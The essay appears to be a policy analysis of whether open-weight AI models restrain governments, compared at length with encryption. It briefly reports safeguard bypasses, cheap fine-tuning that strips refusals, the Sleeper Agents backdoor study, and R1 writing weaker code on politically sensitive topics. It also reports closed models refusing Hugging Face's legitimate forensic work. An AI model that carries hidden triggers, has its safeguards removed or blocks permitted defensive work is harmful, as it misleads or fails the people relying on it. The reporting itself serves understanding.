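Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* reports that a judge struck down a federal rule on gun kits because it conflicted with a colonial tradition of home gunsmithing. The Supreme Court had upheld the rule in 2025, but it decided only whether Congress had authorised the rule. If higher courts accept a right to make guns, that right could help publishers of gun files more than the First Amendment has. Defense Distributed's Second Amendment claim against New Jersey failed because it didn't allege that the state's law had stopped anyone from printing a gun. Developers of AI models can't point to a comparable colonial tradition.

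The Supreme Court may soon clarify which weapons the Second Amendment covers. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026* (2026) reports that the Court has agreed to decide whether Americans have a right to own AR-15-type rifles. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Supreme Court To Put New Jersey's Gun Ban Appeal* reports that argument is set for 2 December 2026, with a decision expected by summer 2027. A broad ruling would help gun owners, but it would not extend the right to model weights, because a file of numbers is not something a person can bear.

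Persuading a court that weights are arms could also backfire. Opponents of the encryption controls made free speech claims in court because they wanted to escape the rules on munitions. American law allows background checks on gun buyers and licences for gun dealers, and a developer who had won recognition of models as arms would have a harder time objecting to the same rules for models.

### Right-to-compute laws

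Some state legislators have tried to protect AI by statute instead. Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. It requires the state to show that any restriction on privately owning or lawfully using computational resources is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is close to the strictest test courts use for limits on speech. The law defines computational resources to include software and machine learning as well as hardware, so someone in Montana who runs an open model at home has a better defence against the state than the First Amendment currently guarantees. Legislators in New Hampshire and elsewhere have proposed similar measures.

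The Montana law has obvious gaps as a protection against tyranny. It covers only lawful purposes, and a legislature can change what is lawful or repeal the statute. It also binds only state and local government, while the restrictions that worry AI developers most have come from the federal government. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June. Federal law overrides state law, so Montana could not have exempted its residents from that order.

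## Open weights and governments in 2025 and 2026

American courts may take years to settle whether anyone has a right to publish weights, but people have been downloading capable open models since at least January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry by releasing an open reasoning model. Dissidents, companies and police forces have used open models since then, and their use provides some direct evidence about the protection claim. Most of that evidence is recent, and much of it comes from interested parties.

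### Dissidents and their laptops

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a New York charity that supports dissidents, makes the most direct case for open weights as a tool against dictators. His November 2026 Journal of Democracy article, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, begins with an imaginary woman in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, a company receives her questions and the authorities may obtain them. Running a downloaded model on her laptop keeps her questions there, and in this version of the story she finishes before dawn and the government has to respond.

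Gladstein argues that activists have plenty of ideas but few staff, and that an AI assistant can do much of the work they lack the staff for. Dictators already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so he thinks their opponents need it too. He rules out closed models because they leave records and generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which billions of people don't have. He says nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face.

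He exaggerates the last two points. The big chatbots have free versions, though their makers don't offer them in some of the countries where dissidents most need help, including Iran. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so people there have to use mirror sites or Chinese platforms. His point about records is much stronger.

Gladstein says HRF has trained dozens of activists in the past year to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The activists include Srdja Popovic, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000; the Afghan technology entrepreneur Roya Mahboob; and the Venezuelan opposition leader Leopoldo López. Gladstein has seen activists with no programming skills build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the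 internet is down.

It is unclear how much of this work depended on open weights. Gladstein's earlier Journal of Democracy article, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, traces HRF's change of strategy to OpenClaw, a free agent program that became popular in January 2026. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine but sends requests to whichever model the user chooses, which can be a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT or an open one such as DeepSeek. An activist who connects it to Claude sends every request to Anthropic. Gladstein also credits Replit and Lovable, two commercial services that build websites from plain instructions. In July he still described activists running models on their own devices as something for the future.

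By November he had not changed his mind about the technology. He calls local AI the "holy grail" but says it is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need. Larger open models need better hardware than most activists own. Activists can rent a server, but then a company controls the machine. The Human Rights Foundation also teaches simpler uses, and one of its newsletters recommends a beginners' tutorial on LM Studio, an application for running models on a home computer.

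Gladstein works with the organisation whose training he praises, and his evidence is mostly what he has seen himself. Independent evidence is hard to find. He may be right that activists who use AI agents get far more done, but that would support AI in general. To show that open weights made the difference, he would need cases in which a closed model would have exposed someone or turned them away.

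A local model also protects only part of an activist's work. An agent that books travel or emails supporters leaves records with the airline and the email provider. Spyware such as Pegasus can read what someone types into a local model. A protest organiser eventually has to tell people where to meet, and running the model locally doesn't protect that message.

### Government demands for chatbot records

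Governments ask AI companies for people's conversations far more often than they did two years ago. The table combines OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 with its later counts. Content requests are for what a user typed or what the model answered, while non-content requests are for account information.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Total |
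|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total grew about elevenfold between the first period and the last, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic received two content requests in the same six months, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It provided data for seven of 20 non-content requests.

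These numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, but they are likely to keep growing. In October 2025 Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre, discussed what may have been the first publicly known warrant for ChatGPT prompts. It predicted more such warrants once investigators learned that a company could produce the prompts.

The totals don't separate political cases from ordinary crime, but most of the cases reporters have found are ordinary crime. Levenson (2026), in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, describes a Florida man charged with murdering two students. Prosecutors say he had asked ChatGPT what would happen to a person put in a garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. Few people would want to deny the police that conversation, but a government that has made protest a crime can use the same legal procedure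 against a protester.

AI companies sometimes contact the police without being asked. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that Anthropic's systems flagged a Florida woman's conversations in October 2026, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the police, who charged her. In another case, an American judge ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude lacked the protection that conversations with a lawyer have.

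Safety measures can add to the records that AI companies hold. Anthropic released its Fable model in June 2026 with a requirement that the company keep customers' data for 30 days so that staff could study attempts to get around the safeguards. This is a reasonable way to catch hackers, but it also lets police with a warrant ask for a month of conversations. Nebraska police got Jessica Burgess's messages from Meta in much the same way.

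### The order against Fable and Mythos

The US government cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes the letter, which the government did not publish. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties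 if it disobeyed. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The bypass supposedly gave users the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write programs that exploit them.

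Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes this. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process that Congress had set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the government's evidence.

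Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, and suggests that the Commerce Department could end that speculation by explaining the threat publicly. Nobody has proved this motive. Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign intelligence services had some basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it knows of no precedent for a rule covering every foreigner in every country.

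The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and remote access is all that a closed model's customers get. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. Anthropic complied with the order within hours, and one of its customers, which had employees in Canada, later sued to overturn it.

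On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the government's request, another AI developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it said it had shared with the government. The following week Lutnick withdrew the controls on both of Anthropic's models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as saying the department had reassessed the risk of diversion. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

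Officials investigated Phil Zimmermann for almost three years and never removed PGP from circulation, but Lutnick used a single letter to take away a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The letter is the best recent evidence that users of a closed model depend on the government that regulates its maker.

Governments abroad reached much the same conclusion. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. They recommend open weights as one of several precautions, along with negotiated guarantees of access and shared computing facilities. They also warn that open weights are more exposed to politics than people assume. An open model already downloaded would have kept working in June, though it would have been less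 capable than Fable.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

A closed model can also stay online but refuse a task, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's machines. They then stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

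Hugging Face used language models to go through the log, reconstruct the timeline, and separate real damage from decoys. The closed models it tried first refused much of this work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator who submitted attack commands from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It says that AI let it finish in hours work that usually takes days.

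Coin Center calls such safeguards "friendly fire", but Hugging Face is more cautious. It says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advises companies to choose and test an open model before they need one. That seems the more sensible lesson from a single incident, especially since Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, which gave it good reason to draw a stronger conclusion.

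The attackers were not a government, but people who investigate governments could face the same problem. A human rights group that finds spyware on a journalist's phone has to analyse the same kind of hostile code, and a closed model might refuse to help. AI companies could solve this by approving known defenders in advance, much as the US government approved Mythos 5 for organisations that run critical infrastructure. But a group investigating its own government's spyware is unlikely to appear on a list that the same government has to approve.

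### Open models in the hands of the state

Police and armies benefit from private, unrestricted models for the same reasons. The best-documented case comes from a report that OpenAI published in February 2026 about a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". These reports suggested that the police had gone ahead with the campaign without ChatGPT.

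The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, most of them Chinese, running on the operators' own machines. HEAL Security names DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both of which anyone can download, and says the operators used local models for monitoring, profiling and writing content.

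NDTV's *A Secret Chinese Campaign Was Exposed By 1 Mistake* gives examples of the tactics. Operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. They forged US county court documents to persuade a social media company to remove a dissident's account. They also faked another dissident's death with a false obituary and pictures of a gravestone. OpenAI's investigators matched the death claim to rumours that circulated online in 2023.

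OpenAI has a commercial interest in this account because it sells closed models, and much of the account rests on what one user typed. But the investigators found independent traces of several operations. The case complicates the arguments of both sides of the debate. ChatGPT's refusal apparently didn't stop the campaign, because the police had other models. But the campaign became public only because an official had used a closed model as a diary. If he had used DeepSeek for that too, OpenAI would have had no record to find, and the privacy that protects Gladstein's hypothetical dissident would also have protected the officials pursuing people like her.

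The Chinese army is interested in the same models. In 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of requests for tools based specifically on DeepSeek in six months of documents on a military procurement site. These were a very small share of the site's roughly 25,000 notices a day, and a request doesn't show that anyone built the tool or that it worked. The foundation also found some use by the police, though less. Chinese military researchers had built a chatbot on Meta's Llama model by 2024. Meta's licence prohibited military use and the company could object, but it could not take the model back.

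None of this shows that China's surveillance depends on open weights. The government has its own AI companies and could order them to supply it with closed models. Language models are also only one part of a surveillance system. HRF's newsletter describes a *New York Times* report on an unsecured police dashboard, apparently built for officials in the city of Zhangjiakou. The dashboard combined personal data and facial recognition to track foreigners and held nearly 12,000 entries. An opposition group that downloaded a model as good as the one the police use would still lack their files and cameras.

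Open weights probably make more difference to governments that can't build good models themselves. A poor dictatorship can now automate its censorship by downloading a model and running it on some servers, without an AI industry of its own or permission from Washington. Well-documented cases from such countries are harder to find than cases from China.

### Censorship inside the weights

A dissident who downloads a Chinese model also gets a model trained to avoid certain political topics. Chinese law requires public chatbots to respect the Communist Party's limits on political speech, and developers train their models accordingly. Some of that training remains in the published weights, so it still affects the model's answers when someone runs it offline in another country.

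In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a rival government, but European researchers have found similar problems. In a 2026 article, the Jamestown Foundation summarises three European assessments of leading Chinese models, which found controls that went beyond China's domestic politics. For example, the models gave distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

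The case closest to the tyranny argument comes from Uganda, where developers adapted Qwen-3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into a chatbot for local languages. According to the foundation, researchers at the China Media Project found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred views on China and also softened criticism of Uganda's government. It isn't clear why it softened that criticism, since Alibaba had no obvious reason to protect Uganda's president. The model may have learned a general caution about criticising governments, or the local developers' changes may have caused it.

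Softened answers are in some ways worse than refusals. A user who asks about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, but a Ugandan who gets a mild answer about her president may not notice that anything is missing. Many users also don't know which model they are using. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the Japanese government, was built on DeepSeek V3. Outsiders discovered this from its configuration files. Singapore's flagship model is built on Qwen. Neither example shows that the finished model censors anything, since developers can change a base model a great deal.

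Defenders of open weights can rightly reply that people with the weights can retrain them. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's model retrained to answer questions about subjects China censors. Only the developer could have done that to a closed Chinese model. But retraining takes money and skill, and whoever does it has to know what to look for. The Jamestown Foundation warns that a model's original political limits can survive when local developers adapt it for their own use.

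Dissidents face a further problem because much of the supply of new models depends on Beijing. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's first success, yet Chinese companies have kept releasing open models. Xi Jinping has publicly encouraged them, but the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and a standards body has begun drafting rules on how companies release open models and how others reuse them. HRF welcomes signs that AI companies in democracies are investing more in open models, because Chinese models now dominate.

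### Whether any government has been restrained

There appears to be no well-documented case so far of a government dropping a policy, freeing a prisoner or losing power because its opponents had open weights. Gladstein's article includes an imaginary example in which a government has to respond to a protest. The real activists he describes have made websites, apps and reports, which may help them win something later. Successes could also be invisible, as with encrypted messaging, and researchers have had less than two years to look for them since DeepSeek's model came out.

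Open weights may have put some pressure on the US government, but from other countries rather than its own citizens. Coin Center points to a diplomatic cable, which Reuters published in the summer of 2026, in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly asked American diplomats to play down fears of AI "kill switches" because he worried that foreign countries would abandon American models. Fears of a kill switch matter more when a country can replace an American model with a free Chinese one. Open weights may therefore have given Washington more reason not to cut off foreign users.

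There is no sign that this pressure influenced Lutnick's decision to lift the controls on Fable. He cited a new assessment of the risk, and Anthropic had made concessions. Even if it did, the main winners would have been foreign governments and companies that want a reliable supply of AI. Some of those governments are dictatorships, which would have one less reason to treat their citizens well if they no longer worried about Washington cutting them off.

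## How model weights differ from encryption

There is little direct evidence so far that open weights restrain governments, so defenders of open weights rely heavily on the example of encryption. An encryption program and a set of model weights are both files that people can copy for almost nothing. The differences arise when people use the files or need new ones.

### Compute

A long encryption key protects a dissident with an old laptop as well as it protects an intelligence agency, but a model is more useful to whoever has more computers. A ministry with a data centre can run a larger model than the dissident can, run thousands of copies at once, and let each copy work longer on a problem.

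Memory is the first obstacle for a private user. Moonshot's latest Kimi model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed to half a byte each. The user would need 44 good home graphics cards, with 32 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model. Keeping most of it in slower memory is possible, but each answer would take much longer. A model with 8 billion weights needs only 4 gigabytes at the same compression and runs on an ordinary laptop.

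Electricity gives a rough idea of the gap between home users and the largest operators. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, comes second at about 946 megawatts. The whole city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Assume that a powerful home graphics card draws 450 watts:

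- New Carlisle: 1,037,000,000 ÷ 450 ≈ 2.3 million cards
- Colossus 2: 946,000,000 ÷ 450 ≈ 2.1 million cards

Gamers own far more cards than that, which is why Howard thought volunteers could pool theirs to train a model. But electricity use is a poor measure of computing. New Carlisle draws more power than Colossus 2, yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still lists Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity. Epoch AI had projected that Colossus 2 would match 1.4 million H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. If one H100 has the computing capacity of five home cards, which is only an illustrative guess, volunteers would need 7 million cards to match that.

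Volunteers would also have to connect their chips over home internet connections, which are much slower than the cables in a data centre. At two bytes per weight, one full set of changes to a 2.8-trillion-weight model would take more than five days to send at 100 megabits a second, and training requires a great many such exchanges. Researchers have found ways to send much less data, but the volunteers would still have to keep up with growing data centres. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

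The comparison exaggerates the state's advantage in one respect, because companies own these data centres and use them mostly for their own training and paying customers. A government would have to buy or commandeer the capacity.

Defenders of open weights can also point out that small models have improved. RedMonk (2026), a software analyst firm, compared scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A Llama model with 7 billion weights scored about 15 percent in July 2023, and a Granite model with 8 billion scored 93 percent in May 2026. RedMonk acknowledges that the best models solved this test long ago, so the scores don't show how well a small model would do on harder work. Gomes also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years.

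These gains help the police as well as the dissident, so their value to her depends on the task. Open weights work much like encryption when she wants a leaflet translated, because she only needs a model that translates well, even if the police own a better one. They don't work like encryption when she wants to find the flaws in her phone before the police do, because the police's better model and extra machines put her at a disadvantage.

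### How open models age

The AES cipher, which the US government adopted as a standard in 2001, is still secure. Ciphers can become insecure over time, as the 56-bit keys of the 1970s did when they became too short, and a large quantum computer would break RSA. But people usually have years to prepare a replacement.

Open models fall behind much faster than encryption does. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index, which combines many tests. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

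Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes one, a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports others from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Measure | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
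| Epoch AI's furniture test | about 7 months |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, July 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | about 8 months |

A delay of a few months would matter little, but it will stay that short only while companies keep publishing weights. If they stopped today and closed models continued to improve at the same pace, a four-month delay would grow to 16 months after a year and 28 months after two.

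A downloaded model doesn't get worse over time, and recent ones are good. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion. It also says that nobody did any economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which is surely an exaggeration. But if that is roughly right, a halt to new releases in early 2025 would have left the public with models of little practical use.

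Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) told the US government that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. This has mostly remained true since then, but it depends on companies choosing to release their models, and they may stop.

### Who can make the next model

If Zimmermann had gone to prison in 1993, PGP's volunteers could have carried on without him, because they could read the source code to see how everything worked.

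*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that people who have only a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to adjust its behaviour, but cannot rebuild it without the training data, which companies rarely publish. The paper compares the problem to working out a recipe from a finished cake. Even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. Apple, by contrast, built its operating systems on open-source software that other people had written, and took it in its own direction.

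They slightly understate what outsiders can do. Many developers publish papers on their methods, and a newcomer can train a model on the outputs of an existing open model. But the newcomer still needs a lot of compute, so the supply of strong open models depends on companies that can afford to make them and see some advantage in giving them away.

The advantage is usually commercial. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma says Alibaba publishes its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma compares the strategy to Huawei's sale of telephone networks to poorer countries, which then depended on the company for later equipment. A country can keep a model's weights forever, she argues, but it depends on the developer for the next release. Dissidents are in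 a weaker position than the governments she describes because they have no contracts to offer.

Much of that supply now comes from China. According to The National Law Review, roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen alone. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of advanced models. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists the thresholds in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A company would need a licence to export a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard. The draft would ban the export of systems that are very good at hacking.

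Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the size limit, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, and Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The draft exempts anything already public. A ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* promised automatic licences for open-source work, which would let companies export once they had registered. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the rules would not cover access through apps and websites. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreign users access to a model even if it needed permission to publish the weights.

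The rules may amount to paperwork if officials grant the licences automatically. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that companies had to start registering exports immediately, before the draft became law, which no earlier revision of the catalogue had required. The government therefore learns about some planned transfers in advance. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but isn't doing so.

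Defenders of open weights reply, with good reason, that any one government poses little threat because a single willing publisher elsewhere is enough. Sharma notes that Southeast Asian developers already build on both American and Chinese models to avoid depending on either country. But *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Washington and Beijing had both signalled plans to rein in open weights. If both did so, few of the remaining publishers could afford to build a model near the frontier. In the 1990s, by contrast, firms in dozens of countries could write a good encryption program.

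### What outsiders can check

Publishing source code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it carefully. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, sat in public code for two years before researchers found it in 2014. But once they found it, they could point to the faulty lines and correct them. Public mathematics also helped two Microsoft employees recognize that the design of the NSA's random number generator could contain a back door. They warned of this in 2007, six years before the Snowden documents supported their suspicion.

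A file of weights contains no line instructing a model to soften its criticism of a president, so researchers mostly have to question the model and study its answers. Even when they find something odd, they may not learn the cause. Nobel and colleagues cite a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but people without that text can only guess.

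A model can also behave well until a particular trigger appears in its prompt. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows only that such a trigger is possible and hard to remove. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain kinds of machine-learning model can contain planted back doors that no practical test would find.

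A model can endanger an activist even without a deliberate back door. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an accidental effect of the model's political training. An exile group that asked R1 to build its website could therefore have received less secure code than a flower shop would have.

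The defenders' best reply is that closed models are even harder to check. Researchers who have the weights can watch the calculations inside a model, retrain it and publish tests that others can repeat. The file also stays the same, so an activist can keep running the model she tested, while a company can change a hosted model overnight. Outsiders can learn more about an open model than a closed one, but far less than programmers could learn about PGP.

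### Protecting a message and doing work

Encryption only hides information, so a dissident's messages become no easier to read when the secret police encrypt their own. But a model can perform tasks for whoever runs it. The police can use one against the dissident, for example to sort informers' reports or write fake posts, so distributing the weights freely strengthens the police as well as the dissident.

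A local model offers privacy because it runs on the user's own machine. An offline word processor offers the same protection, so the privacy has little to do with the weights.

Gladstein would reply that a model's ability to do work is why activists need it, since they are short of staff and encryption can't write funding applications. Brookings, a Washington think tank, adds that anybody can build a harness for open weights, while a company will build only so many for its own models. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and guides it through a task. Claude Code, for example, is a harness for programming with a closed model. A group that documents torture could build a harness for witness statements, which no company may think worthwhile. The police could also build one for their files, and they could probably hire more programmers to do it.

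Because models can do harmful work, developers train them to refuse some requests, but people with the weights can remove that training. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten hostile examples for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service on a closed model, and the attack also worked on open weights. A human rights group may want a model with weakened safeguards to analyse spyware, but a criminal may want one too. Ciphers have no such safeguards to remove, so governments have a reason for restricting open weights that they lacked for restricting encryption during the crypto wars.

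### Where governments can intervene

Once a company publishes a model, copies spread much as PGP did. The 1.4-terabyte version of Kimi fits on a single hard drive and takes about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) accepts that nobody can recall the weights, though it argues for rules between full openness and full closure. But releasing and running a strong model requires a developer, a chip supplier and often a hosting company, and a government can put pressure on each of them.

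Developers are the easiest group for governments to reach. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the rule exempted published weights, so a company could avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. A California bill, vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by imposing safety duties that developers of the largest open models could not have met, because they can't update or withdraw other people's copies. According to *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, governments never came close to prohibiting open-source software as a whole and tried to restrict only narrow kinds, such as strong encryption.

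Export controls on open models would be milder than a ban but could have much the same effect. Just Security warns that they would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. Defense Distributed already distributes its gun files with such checks.

Governments can also put pressure on the companies that host models. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models and argues that the firms providing access to them are often the better place to act against misuse. Pressure on these firms would affect most users of the largest models, since few people own 44 graphics cards. Users could look for a host abroad, but only 30 countries have public cloud sites with the right kind of chips, according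 to research that Gomes cites.

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay from July 2026, describes how open weights divide the control that a closed provider keeps to itself. One organisation makes the model, another distributes it, a third may fine-tune it and a fourth builds it into a product. The essay lists these parties to decide who should answer for harm. A government that wants to suppress open models could use the same list to decide whom to threaten, but it would have to threaten many more people than Lutnick did when he wrote to Anthropic.

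Chips are the slowest point of control and possibly the most effective. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15 percent, according to Gomes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. One site isn't enough to prove that American export controls caused the gap, but it suggests that Chinese developers have less compute. The controls are also incomplete. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, and DeepSeek trained R1 despite the restrictions.

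### What a ban could achieve

Gomes argues that restricting open models may make the world less safe, and calls this the open-weight paradox. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved software, where officials can see less. Just Security similarly argues that if American developers withdrew, users would move to Chinese models. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

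The evidence for the paradox is mostly indirect. Gomes cites the chip-smuggling case and a Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Neither shows how many people would keep using open weights after a ban, or how good their models would be two years later. The encryption controls of the 1990s are a better guide, and they kept most ordinary users on weak products for years.

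Khawam, writing in Lawfare, defends controls only at the right chokepoints. Sharma thinks Washington can't embargo weights the way it embargoes equipment, and that a true ban on downloads may not be lawful. She writes that every restriction Congress has enacted so far, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, applies to the government's own purchases. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

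A ban could take several forms. The government could forbid its own developers to publish, which would be fairly easy to enforce because there are few of them. It could forbid companies to host or distribute foreign models, which would stop casual users. Or it could make possession a crime, which would mean searching people's disks. American courts would probably resist a ban on possession and might block the other two. But the argument about tyranny concerns a government that no longer obeys its courts, and Ethiopia prosecuted bloggers for using encryption.

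Gomes proposes building controls into chips. New chips would keep a verifiable record of what they ran and limit large unapproved jobs, and an international body somewhat like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would help oversee the system. He recognises that this raises civil liberties problems and that older chips would lack the feature. For anyone worried about tyranny, the proposal closely resembles the Clipper chip. A government that controlled the approvals could stop its opponents from running a model they had already downloaded, a power that export rules never gave officials over PGP.

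Without such chips, even a harsh ban would leave existing copies in use. A small model on a hidden memory stick would translate a leaflet as well as it did before the ban, while the government's models continued to improve.

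## How model weights differ from guns

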